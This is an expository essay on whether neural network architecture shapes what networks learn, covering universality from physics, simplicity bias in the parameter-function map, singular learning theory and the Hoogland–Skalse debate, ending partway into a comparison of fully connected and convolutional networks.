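# Universality in neural networks: how far architecture shapes what a network learns

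## What universality claims about neural networks

The universality hypothesis is that neural networks that differ in their details learn the same thing. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it computes. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. It does not change the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, the pattern of connections, and any rule that makes several connections share one weight. If the hypothesis is right, most choices of architecture affect the resources needed for training more than what the network learns, and a finding about one kind of network is likely to hold for another.

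In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and Joar Skalse disagreed about this in the discussion of Skalse's essay criticising singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters. Hoogland, who defended the theory, suggested that many choices of architecture do not seem to matter for learned representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a network encodes its inputs. He took the word "universality" from physics and random matrix theory. He added that if some form of universality held for neural networks, most details of the parameter-function map (the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes) would be irrelevant.

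Skalse replied that this depends on what "most" means. He wrote that fully connected networks, which he called DNNs, and convolutional networks have "noticeable and meaningful differences" in their macroscopic generalisation behaviour, meaning what they output on inputs that were not in their training data. He said the same of LSTMs and transformers. He thought it fairly likely that such differences could have a large effect on whether a given type of model learns goal-directed behaviour, which is better predicted by assuming that the system selects actions for an outcome than by listing fixed responses.

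Both remarks were brief conjectures. Both could be right, since Hoogland spoke of representations and Skalse of behaviour.

### The analogy with physics and random matrices

As a fluid approaches its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as a power of the distance from the critical temperature. A single-axis magnet, whose atoms point one way or the other along one line, loses its magnetisation in the same way as it warms towards its own critical temperature. The exponent is the same in both, although a fluid and a magnetic crystal have little in common. (Magnets whose atoms can turn freely in all directions have a different exponent.) Physicists calculate the shared exponent from the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* explains that a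 real fluid has the same critical exponents as this model, so a drastic simplification yields exact predictions for a real substance. In two dimensions the exponent for the magnetisation is 1/8, and *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) reports experiments that agreed with this value within their accuracy. For three dimensions, *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* collects measurements on simple fluids, fluid mixtures, single-axis magnets and micellar solutions. They substantially agree, with small discrepancies; two values for the liquid-vapour exponent are 0.324 and 0.341.

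Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Hoogland wrote that symmetries determine the class, but this is incomplete. *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) also lists the dimension of space and the range of the interactions. The range over which units interact is one of the main differences between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. Universality can also hold for some properties of a system and not others. According to *Universality versus nonuniversality in asymmetric fluid criticality* (2013), all fluids belong to the Ising class in their static properties but to another class in their dynamics, and some of their features are not universal.

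Random matrix theory has its own version of universality. It concerns the eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix, a table filled with independent random numbers. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its special directions. *Universality of Wigner random matrices* (2010) surveys proofs that, as the matrix grows, the spacing of neighbouring eigenvalues in the middle of the range approaches that of a matrix with normally distributed entries and the same type of symmetry. This holds whatever the shape of the entries' distribution, as long as the entries average zero and extreme values are rare enough. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random matrices*, proved that these local statistics depend on the distribution only through its first four moments (the mean, the variance and two measures of shape).

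Each of these results specifies a quantity, a limit in which it becomes universal, and a short list of properties that determine the universality class. A universality claim about neural networks would need all three. The obvious candidate for the limit is infinite size. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, but concede that nobody has yet made this idea precise or proved it. There is also more than one such limit. An infinitely wide network hardly changes its internal representations during training if its final layer's weights are scaled down by the square root of the width, but it learns new ones if they are scaled down by the width itself.

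The physical concept applies almost literally to untrained networks with random weights, which Tamai, Okubo and colleagues studied in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023). When two different inputs pass through the layers of such a network, their signals either merge or stay apart, depending on the spread of the weights. Near the boundary between these regimes, the difference between the signals follows power laws. For fully connected networks, the results for several smooth activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit) fall on one curve after rescaling. Convolutional networks with a limited number of filters per layer belong to a different class, called directed percolation. Their exponent is about 0.28 for one-dimensional inputs, compared with 1 for fully connected networks. Tamai and colleagues attribute the difference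 to the local interactions in a convolutional layer combined with the randomness that remains when the number of filters is finite.

So only some details of an architecture stop mattering, which is how universality normally works. However, this finding concerns how signals travel through untrained networks, and it does not settle what trained networks do. To answer Skalse's question, the universal quantity would have to be the behaviour of trained networks, or something that determines it.

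### Four levels of agreement

Two trained networks agree in performance if they get the same score on new inputs from the same source as the training data (in-distribution inputs). They agree in behaviour if they give the same outputs on new inputs, including inputs from a different source (out-of-distribution inputs). They agree in representation if they encode inputs internally in the same way, and in algorithm if they reach the output by the same steps. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to measure such agreement, mainly distinguishes functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare internal activations.

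A toy case shows how networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another. Suppose the training examples are pairs of equal numbers with their sum: (1, 1) gives 2, (2, 2) gives 4, (3, 3) gives 6. Each of the following networks has one hidden layer, which computes values from the pair (x, y), and a readout that turns those values into the output.

| Network | Hidden values | Readout | Output on (2, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
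|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x and y | doubles the first | 4 | 2 |
| B | x and y | adds the two | 4 | 1 |
| C | x + y and y | copies the first | 4 | 1 |
| D | x, y and x + y | adds the first two | 4 | 1 |
| E | x, y and x + y | copies the third | 4 | 1 |

A and B score perfectly on every pair of equal numbers but give different outputs on (1, 0), so equal performance on a test doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. B and C give the same output on every possible input but represent the inputs differently. The hidden patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in B and at 45 degrees in C. D and E have the same outputs and the same hidden values, but D adds at the readout, while E adds in the hidden layer. Deleting the third hidden value reveals this difference, because D still gives the right sum and E gives zero.

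A and B also have identical hidden values but behave differently, so even a perfect match between one layer's representations would not show that Skalse is wrong about behaviour.

The step from B to C is one case of a general construction. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden values and multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of such solutions. They were able to arrange the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still placed items correctly in a hierarchy.

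They also found that among the solutions with the smallest possible weights, the data alone determine which inputs the hidden layer represents as similar. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights pushes it towards representations constrained in this way, but requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs or to have low error on new data does not. Their proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. So when two real networks have similar representations, computing similar functions cannot be the whole reason. Something in the training, or a constraint such as small weights or tolerance of weight noise, must also have narrowed the possible representations.

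Despite its name, the universal approximation theorem belongs to none of these levels. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy if the layer has enough units. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't establish whether training finds them or what the network will do between and beyond its training examples. One architecture can express both A and B above, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

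### The architectures

An inductive bias is a learner's preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, and it can affect which of them a network learns. The architecture contributes to this bias by determining which parts of the input a unit receives, which computations share weights, and what information the network can retain from earlier inputs.

In a fully connected network (FCN), every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and each connection has its own weight. The architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours or which word precedes another, and the network carries nothing over from one input to the next. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) therefore rates the network's bias about relations between parts of the input as very weak.

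A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position of its input. Each unit reads only a small neighbourhood, and all units of one filter share its weights, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner of a picture responds to the same edge anywhere else. Later layers combine neighbourhoods into larger regions. Like the FCN, a CNN has no memory between inputs. *Balanced and Deterministic Weight-sharing Helps Network Performance* (2023) points out that a convolutional layer can be written as a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat in a fixed pattern. A large enough FCN could therefore compute whatever a CNN computes, but the two architectures make different functions easy to learn.

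The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weights at every step. It carries a memory vector of fixed size, which has to hold whatever the network will use later. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and its own previous output. The gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the result to pass on. *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018) notes that LSTMs pack all information into this one common store, which may make it harder to keep items separate and relate them to each other.

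In a transformer, attention lets each position in a sequence take information directly from every permitted position. Each position computes a query, a key and a value, using weights shared by all positions in the layer. It then receives a mix of the values, in proportions set by how well its query matches each key. In a language model, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. The model keeps the keys and values of past positions, so its memory grows with the length of the text, and it does not have to compress earlier text into one vector. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers supply information about position separately.

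Like an LSTM, a state-space model (SSM) has a memory of fixed size. At each step it multiplies its state by one matrix and adds the current input multiplied by another. It then multiplies the state by a third matrix to produce the output. In older SSMs these matrices are the same at every step. In Mamba, the main current example, the update depends on the current input, which lets the model keep some items and ignore others. The new state is still a linear function of the old one, whereas an LSTM also feeds its previous output through nonlinear gates. Linearity lets the model process all steps of a training sequence in parallel, but it limits what a single layer can do with its state in one step.

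### The present case for universality

Simon and colleagues make the strongest recent case that such differences matter less than one would think. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is possible, and they use universality as evidence because behaviour that many systems share should depend on what those systems have in common, and should therefore have a simple explanation. They observe that different architectures perform similarly on many tasks, and their well-known example is CNNs and transformers on images under matched conditions. They also report that internal representations are similar across random starting weights, widths and architectures, and sometimes across training objectives or between vision and language models, and that this similarity grows as models become larger and better.

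Their most striking evidence is behavioural. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps. When researchers gave the same starting noise to a transformer and to a U-Net, a largely convolutional design, the two produced nearly identical images. Both models had seen this kind of noise in training, so the experiment doesn't test out-of-distribution behaviour. Simon and colleagues take such results as strong evidence that different architectures share similar inductive biases. The diffusion result does support this claim, much more than equal scores on image recognition do, since A and B in the table above also have equal scores.

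Part of their explanation lies in the data. No learner can do well on completely arbitrary data, so networks that succeed on images, sound and text must exploit regularities these have in common, such as the power law that word frequencies tend to follow. Networks that learn the same regularities will come to resemble each other. If this is the main cause, architectures should agree most where the data determine the answer and least where the data leave several answers open, because inductive bias has the most influence there.

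Simon and colleagues also caution that the range of settings in which representations converge, and the extent of the convergence, are not fully known. They cite recent work that found the apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured. They list identifying the "representation universality classes" of large models as an open problem. The plural suggests there may be several classes, and if architecture separates some of them, that would fit much of both Hoogland's suggestion and Skalse's reply.

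### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference between two trained networks to their architectures, an experimenter has to keep everything else about the training the same. Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into the architecture, the data, the task (the objective that training optimises) and the learning rule. The learning rule includes the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

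Matching the data is simple, because both networks can get the same examples, with the same preprocessing and the same artificial variations, such as mirrored or cropped pictures. Matching compute is less straightforward. A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions, so a CNN with as many weights as an FCN performs far more arithmetic. An experimenter can match the number of weights or the number of operations, but seldom both, and has to say which.

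A fair comparison of architectures puts equal effort into finding good settings for each, because the best learning rate depends on the network. A rate that suits one architecture may work very badly for another. Even among transformers that differ only in width, the best rate under the standard set-up falls as the width grows. Some settings also change what kind of solution training reaches. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a smaller one. When its output is scaled by 0.1, the weights move a long way and line up with the features of the smaller network. When the output is scaled by 30, the weights barely move, although the error still drops. The architecture is the same in both runs, so someone comparing architectures carelessly could easily mistake an effect of this size for an effect of architecture.

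The last requirement is to repeat each run with different seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data, and runs of one architecture that differ only in their seeds can come out differently. If five such runs of a CNN score between 60 and 80 per cent on out-of-distribution inputs, a single transformer run at 75 per cent is no evidence of a difference, and a single run at 90 per cent is only weak evidence. The spread between seeds also gives the universality hypothesis a testable form. Two architectures count as learning the same thing, at the level of performance, behaviour, representation or algorithm, if they differ at that level no more than two runs of the same architecture do.

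## How an architecture favours some functions over others

A network with random weights computes some function, though usually a useless one. Across many random settings of the weights, some functions turn up far more often than others, and the architecture strongly influences which. In his reply to Hoogland, Skalse attributed the differences between architectures to their parameter-function maps, which link each setting of the weights to the function it produces. He had earlier worked on the subject with physicist Ard Louis's group at Oxford, which argues that the much higher frequency of some functions is the main reason neural networks do well on new inputs at all.

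### The share of weight settings that compute a function

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map m from a set Θ of possible weight settings to a set F of functions that the network can express. Usually many settings give the same function. If the weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the network computes a function f with probability P(f), the share of weight settings that m maps to f.

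Two toy networks show how architecture alone can change P(f). Each has two weights, a and b, which can be 0 or 1, and each outputs its input multiplied by a number c. In the product network, c is a times b, and in the maximum network, c is the larger of a and b. Both can compute two functions, "always zero" (when c is 0) and "copy the input" (when c is 1). The product network copies its input in only one of the four possible weight settings, when both weights are 1, so P(copy) is 1/4. The maximum network copies its input in three of the four, so P(copy) is 3/4.

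Suppose the only training example is that input 0 gives output 0. Both functions fit it. If training picks at random among the weight settings that fit, then on the new input 1 the product network outputs 0 in three runs out of four, while the maximum network outputs 1 in three runs out of four. The two networks have the same number of weights, express the same functions and were trained on the same data. Adding the example that input 1 gives output 1 removes the difference, because only one function still fits.

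In Bayesian terms, P(f) is a prior, the probability of each function before any data. The data rule out the functions that do not fit. Dividing P(f) by the total probability of the remaining functions gives the posterior, the probability of each one given the data. If one remaining function was more probable than another under the prior, it stays more probable by the same factor.

### Why complex functions are rare

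For real networks nobody can list all the weight settings, but a general argument limits how common a complex function can be. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's full table of outputs. Imagine sending f to someone who knows the architecture. In principle the receiver can run through every weight setting, at some finite precision, and work out the probability of every function. Sender and receiver can then agree on a code that gives frequent functions short codewords. Coding theory guarantees a code in which f needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that takes up an eighth of all settings needs about three. The codeword and a description of the architecture together describe f completely. If the description of the architecture takes c bits, the shortest description of f cannot be much longer than the sum:

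K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the probability of f. The argument is useful only if c is small compared with K(f), which is generally true for neural networks because a few lines of code can specify an architecture with millions of weights. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Valle Pérez and colleagues replace it with a measure that can be computed, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression algorithm finds many repeated patterns in the string of outputs. They write the bound as P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is now the computable measure, and a and b depend on the map but not on f.

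This derivation applies to any map with a short description in which many inputs lead to the same output, not only to neural networks. The same bound works well for the map from RNA sequences to their folded shapes and for a map used in financial mathematics to price options. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the derivation shows what form a bias must take if there is one, but does not prove that a map is biased.

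The bound is also only an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be very rare. Statistical lower bounds show that a random draw will typically produce a function whose probability is close to this limit, but they concern only the functions that random draws usually produce. Many simple functions may still almost never appear. Two architectures can therefore both obey the bound and differ in which simple functions they rarely produce. The toy networks both obey it, since c is much larger than the complexity of either of their functions, yet their biases are opposite. The bound gives a weak form of universality, in that complex functions are rare across architectures, but it does not determine which simple functions are rare, and architectures differ in this.

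### What random sampling found

To measure P(f) directly, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. It had seven binary inputs (each 0 or 1), two fully connected hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same one twice.

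They found that a few functions accounted for a large share of the draws. The probability of the function at rank r fitted 1/(88.7 r), a law with no adjustable parameters, which gives the most common function about one draw in ninety. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference. They estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can measure only about ten.

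They also drew random weights for a four-layer CNN and recorded how it labelled 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Here too the more probable labellings were simpler, in the sense that fewer inputs lay near a boundary between classes. An FCN and a CNN thus share a bias towards simplicity, but the experiment did not test whether they favour the same simple functions.

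A theorem connects these probabilities with errors on new data. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all n training examples. If a learner picks among the functions that fit in proportion to P(f), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error ε on new in-distribution examples satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and δ = 0.05. If every labelling is equally likely, P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on the error is about 51 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. If random weights fit the examples with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still too small to observe in practice, the bound falls to about 8 per cent. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) for FCNs and CNNs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and obtained bounds that followed the real errors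 well.

This early work could not change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have produced the good results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed that objection in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using an FCN with ten layers of 40 tanh units and again seven binary inputs. Tanh units level off at −1 and 1 for large inputs. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 moves such a network from an ordered to a chaotic regime and weakens its bias towards simplicity.

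The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. With a standard deviation of 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth, so a randomly drawn function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20. In the network with a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, yet almost every function drawn was complex.

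Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance. On simple target functions, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. Its most common mistake was to learn something simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually learned something more complex. Both did badly on very complex targets. The same pattern appeared in FCNs trained on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, where larger initial weights and more layers both led to more errors.

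This is good evidence that the bias itself causes the good generalisation, at least in FCNs. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because the spread of the starting weights is part of the learning rule, and the layers and connections stayed the same. The spread of the weights hardly matters for ReLU networks, but for tanh networks P(f) depends on both the map and the distribution of the weights, so describing an architecture's bias requires stating how large its weights are.

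### Which components set the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) changed the components of untrained networks one at a time. They drew random weights, computed the output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: how quickly it oscillates, how high the powers are in a polynomial that reproduces it, and how poorly it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

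Fully connected ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Weight size does not matter in these networks because multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by three only multiplies its output by three, without changing the function's shape. A tanh unit with large weights, by contrast, becomes a sharp step. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Width had no effect on complexity, even though a wider network can express more functions.

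Other components also affected the bias. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the influence of weight size. Gating, in which one set of values multiplies another, made the functions more complex, even with ReLUs. Transformers contain all three, since attention also multiplies one set of values by another, and LSTMs contain gates. But Teney and colleagues measured gating only in feed-forward networks, so the result doesn't show how an LSTM's bias compares with a transformer's.

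For transformers, they generated 1,000 sequences from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each sequence, they drew new random weights, started from a random token (a word or piece of a word) and had the model generate 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly simple. Replacing the standard units with ReLUs made them even simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex, much as in the fully connected networks.

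A bias towards simplicity is common, but network designers can remove it. Teney and colleagues built a network that, with random weights, computes functions that contain all frequencies equally and look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless on new inputs.

They also trained networks on a task that depends on the remainder of a sum, such as deciding whether the sum of several integers leaves a small remainder when divided by 4. The rule can be written in one line, but its output oscillates as the sum grows. A ReLU network solved only the version with the slowest oscillation. On the faster ones it fitted every training example but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units solved every version once a fixed multiplier in front of the units had shifted their bias towards higher complexity. The ReLU result illustrates a possibility the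 bound leaves open, that an architecture can fail to favour a function with a short description. Skalse suspects that fully connected networks favour functions that a small circuit of logic gates can compute. It is still unknown which measure of simplicity fits which architecture, and finding out would reveal more about how architectures differ than knowing that they all favour simplicity by some measure.

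Teney and colleagues tested behaviour out of distribution with networks trained on digits placed next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. In the test sets, only one of the two still did. Networks with a bias towards very simple functions relied on the colour, and networks with a somewhat weaker bias relied more on the digit. The multiplier that produced this difference is a fixed part of the network, so a change of architecture altered which feature the network relied on when the training data fitted both. This supports Skalse's general claim, although the change was much smaller than that from an FCN to a CNN.

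Complexity is only a rough summary of these biases. Not every type of unit could solve the remainder task, even with a tuned multiplier, and when plotted, each type's random functions show characteristic patterns that no complexity score captures. Most of the networks in the study were also small.

### Does training resemble random sampling?

The argument from random weights to trained networks also needs a premise about training. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a few training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on them. Louis (2024) separates the hypothesis that the parameter-function map is strongly biased towards simple functions from the hypothesis that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, as drawing random weights until one setting fits would. The first could be true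 even if the second were false.

The main direct test is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis. They trained standard networks many times on several data sets, estimated how often SGD arrives at each function that fits the training data, and compared this with the function's posterior probability. The two correlated well, even among the small fraction of functions that were likely under both, and they concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias. Mingard and colleagues later predicted the complexity of the functions SGD learns by multiplying the measured prior over complexity by a term that depends only on the data. The predictions followed the main trends for both the strongly and the weakly biased network.

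It is less clear why this should work. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which SGD would behave like a known sampling method. The random error in its steps would have to be equally large in every direction and stay the same throughout training, and neither condition is guaranteed in real training. Louis describes a different conjecture, that when probabilities differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, an optimiser can depart from exact sampling by a factor of a thousand and still find much the same functions. This would explain why the optimiser and exact sampling share the same broad bias. It would not explain which of two simple functions with similar probabilities the network learns, because there a factor of a thousand decides the outcome. Many of the differences between architectures may be finer differences of this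 kind.

In the discussion of Skalse's essay, one participant objected that the gap between SGD and sampling matters a great deal, because networks that learn to add numbers modulo some base sometimes memorise their examples when a general solution exists. Skalse answered that sampling would also produce the memorising solution now and then, and asked whether it appears more often than its posterior probability predicts. That is the right test, but neither had figures. Mingard and colleagues say that their account concerns why large networks generalise at all, and leaves room for SGD to add useful biases. They expect feature learning to be part of why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from the optimiser's biases.

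*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) sets out a way to separate the influence of SGD from that of the architecture. It compares networks trained by SGD with networks found by guessing random weights until one setting fits every training example, and then varies the width or depth. If test accuracy changes in the same way for both kinds of network, the architecture is responsible; otherwise, SGD also contributes. Guessing is feasible only with few training examples, so most of the evidence on this question comes from small problems.

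Teney and colleagues began gradient descent from weights that already computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and training did not lead to a complex solution. Training therefore does not simply preserve the starting function, so the correlation between untrained and trained networks must come from what they have in common, which includes the map from weights to functions.

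### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Hoogland defended, offers a different account of why redundant weights can be harmless. It treats the network as a Bayesian learner with a prior over weights. Let V(t) be the share of weight settings, under this prior, whose expected error exceeds that of the true function by less than t. As t shrinks, V(t) shrinks roughly as

V(t) ≈ C · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(μ−1).

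The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and μ is its multiplicity. If one weight w has to be zero and the error is w², the good settings form an interval whose length is proportional to √t, so λ is 1/2. If two weights both have to be zero and the error is the sum of their squares, the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to t, so λ is 1. If only the product of the two weights has to be zero, the good settings form a cross along both axes. This redundancy gives the pair the same λ as a single weight, 1/2, with a μ of 2.

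With n training examples, the posterior weight of a region around a setting w depends on its free energy, which is approximately

n·L(w) + λ log n − (μ − 1) log log n,

where L(w) is the average loss. Lower is better. Among regions with equal loss, those with the smallest λ win once n is large enough. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in the discussion that the expected error of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n. A network with a million weights can thus generalise like a much smaller model if its λ is small.

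Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objected that a small learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. His example is a polynomial with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant is simpler, but Skalse wrote that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged. If so, a learner can satisfy the assumptions of singular learning theory and still favour the more complex function.

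The learning coefficient λ can be worked out by hand and is the same for both functions. Suppose the true function is f(x) = 1, the inputs vary enough to tell the five powers of x apart, and the prior gives weight to all the relevant settings. The error is then small exactly when all five coefficients of the polynomial are close to their true values, and since no weight appears in two coefficients, their contributions to λ add up. A coefficient that has to be 1 contributes 1/2, and so does one that has to be 0, however many weights it is a product of, as in the example of the cross. The total is 5/2 for f(x) = 1, for x⁴ and for the powers in between, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five separate coefficients. If the loss covers only one data point, (1, 1), λ is 1/2 everywhere.

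The multiplicities do differ. A coefficient that is a product of k weights adds k − 1 to the exponent of the logarithm if it has to be 0, and nothing if it has to be 1. For f(x) = 1, the zero coefficients have one, two, three and four weights, which gives an exponent of 6 and μ = 7. For x⁴, they have two, three, four and five, which gives an exponent of 10 and μ = 11. Apart from constants, the volume for x⁴ is larger only by a factor of (log 1/t)⁴.

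Skalse's larger point still holds after this correction. At finite precision the logarithmic factors can be substantial. If each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a product of five weights lies within 0.01 of zero in about half of all draws, while a single weight does in one draw out of a hundred. Random weights will therefore tend to suppress the constant term and keep x⁴, a bias in the parameter-function map that λ doesn't reflect. Examples in which λ itself favours the more complex function are also easy to build. For f(x) = bx + a³, the learning coefficient is 1 if the truth is f(x) = 1, but only 2/3 if the truth is f(x) = x, because a³ stays close to zero over a wide range of a.

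Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, replied to an earlier version of the polynomial. He was not sure which function had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that models of the kind Skalse wanted exist. He argued that they do not count against the theory, because λ measures how many more bits are needed to improve an almost correct weight setting within a given model, and was never meant to measure how short a function's description is. The number of bits depends on the parameterisation, so the constant function can be complex by this standard and x⁴ simple. Foré similarly argued that the theory does not ignore the map, because λ is calculated from the data distribution, the prior and the map together.

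Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do so well on the data people care about. He agreed that the theory does not yet answer this, and Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. By the end they disagreed mainly about where to look next, and both expected the theory to be more useful for explaining sudden changes during training.

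Hoogland replied that the polynomial is untypical. Its redundancies are the same at every weight setting, whereas those of a neural network vary with the weights and may be greater where the function is simple. In a ReLU network with one input, the output is a chain of straight segments. When two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, and this freedom exists only because the function has become simpler. Another participant noted that a network of width four that imitates one of width three has a spare unit, whose weights can vary in some ways without changing the output. Skalse accepted that λ and simplicity are almost certainly correlated in neural networks. But this correlation is a fact about their parameter-function maps and has to be established for each architecture. *From SLT to AIT* approaches the problem differently.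 It tries to describe Bayesian learning in neural networks in terms of programs and their lengths, partly because singular learning theory assumes unlimited data from a single source and therefore does not cover out-of-distribution inputs.

### What the loss landscape leaves out

Hoogland also suggested, more boldly, that the loss landscape may already contain all the information relevant to universality. The landscape gives the network's error for each setting of its weights. If he were right, two architectures with the same landscape would be equivalent as far as universality is concerned.

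With squared error there is a simple counterexample. For any network with output f, we can define a second network that has the same weights but outputs 2y − f, where y is the correct answer. If the correct answer is 4 and the first network outputs 3, the second outputs 5, and both have a squared error of 1. The squared errors are equal for every input and every weight setting, so the loss landscapes are identical and gradient descent follows the same path in both. But wherever one network's output is too low, the other's is too high by the same amount.

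That second network is artificial, since its map has the correct answers built in. A more natural example uses the training set of equal pairs from the table of toy networks, where (2, 2) gives 4. One network multiplies the first number by 2w, and another multiplies the sum of the two numbers by w. On equal pairs, their outputs are the same for every value of w, so their losses are too, even with unlimited data of this kind. Training takes both to w = 1. Given (1, 0), the first of these networks then outputs 2 and the other outputs 1. Studying the loss landscape could not have revealed this difference, because the landscape depends only on the outputs for inputs in the training data.

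Skalse at first conceded that with infinite data the landscape determines the map for inputs from the data distribution. He later withdrew this concession, except for noise-free binary classification where the loss is known separately for each input. Even that exception applies only to inputs from the data distribution.

The bold version of the claim is therefore false for behaviour, most clearly out of distribution. A weaker version may still hold. The architectures in use might be alike enough that similar landscapes usually go with similar behaviour, but that would be an empirical regularity explained by their parameter-function maps. Teney and colleagues found similar evidence when they repeated a study by Chiang and colleagues, which had found that networks with random weights generalise well as long as they fit the training data. The result persisted when Teney and colleagues changed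 the loss function, but disappeared when they replaced the fully connected network with their network without a bias towards simplicity. Both changes alter the landscape, but only the second alters the parameter-function map.

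## Fully connected and convolutional networks

Skalse's first example of architectures that generalise differently was FCNs and CNNs. The comparison is clean because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with only two restrictions on its weights, locality and weight sharing.

### What the two restrictions rule out

Locality limits each unit to a small window, so a single layer cannot swap the top and bottom halves of a picture. Weight sharing makes a layer treat all positions alike, so it cannot brighten only the left half of a picture. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) treats CNNs as a special case of locally connected networks, which have locality but not weight sharing.

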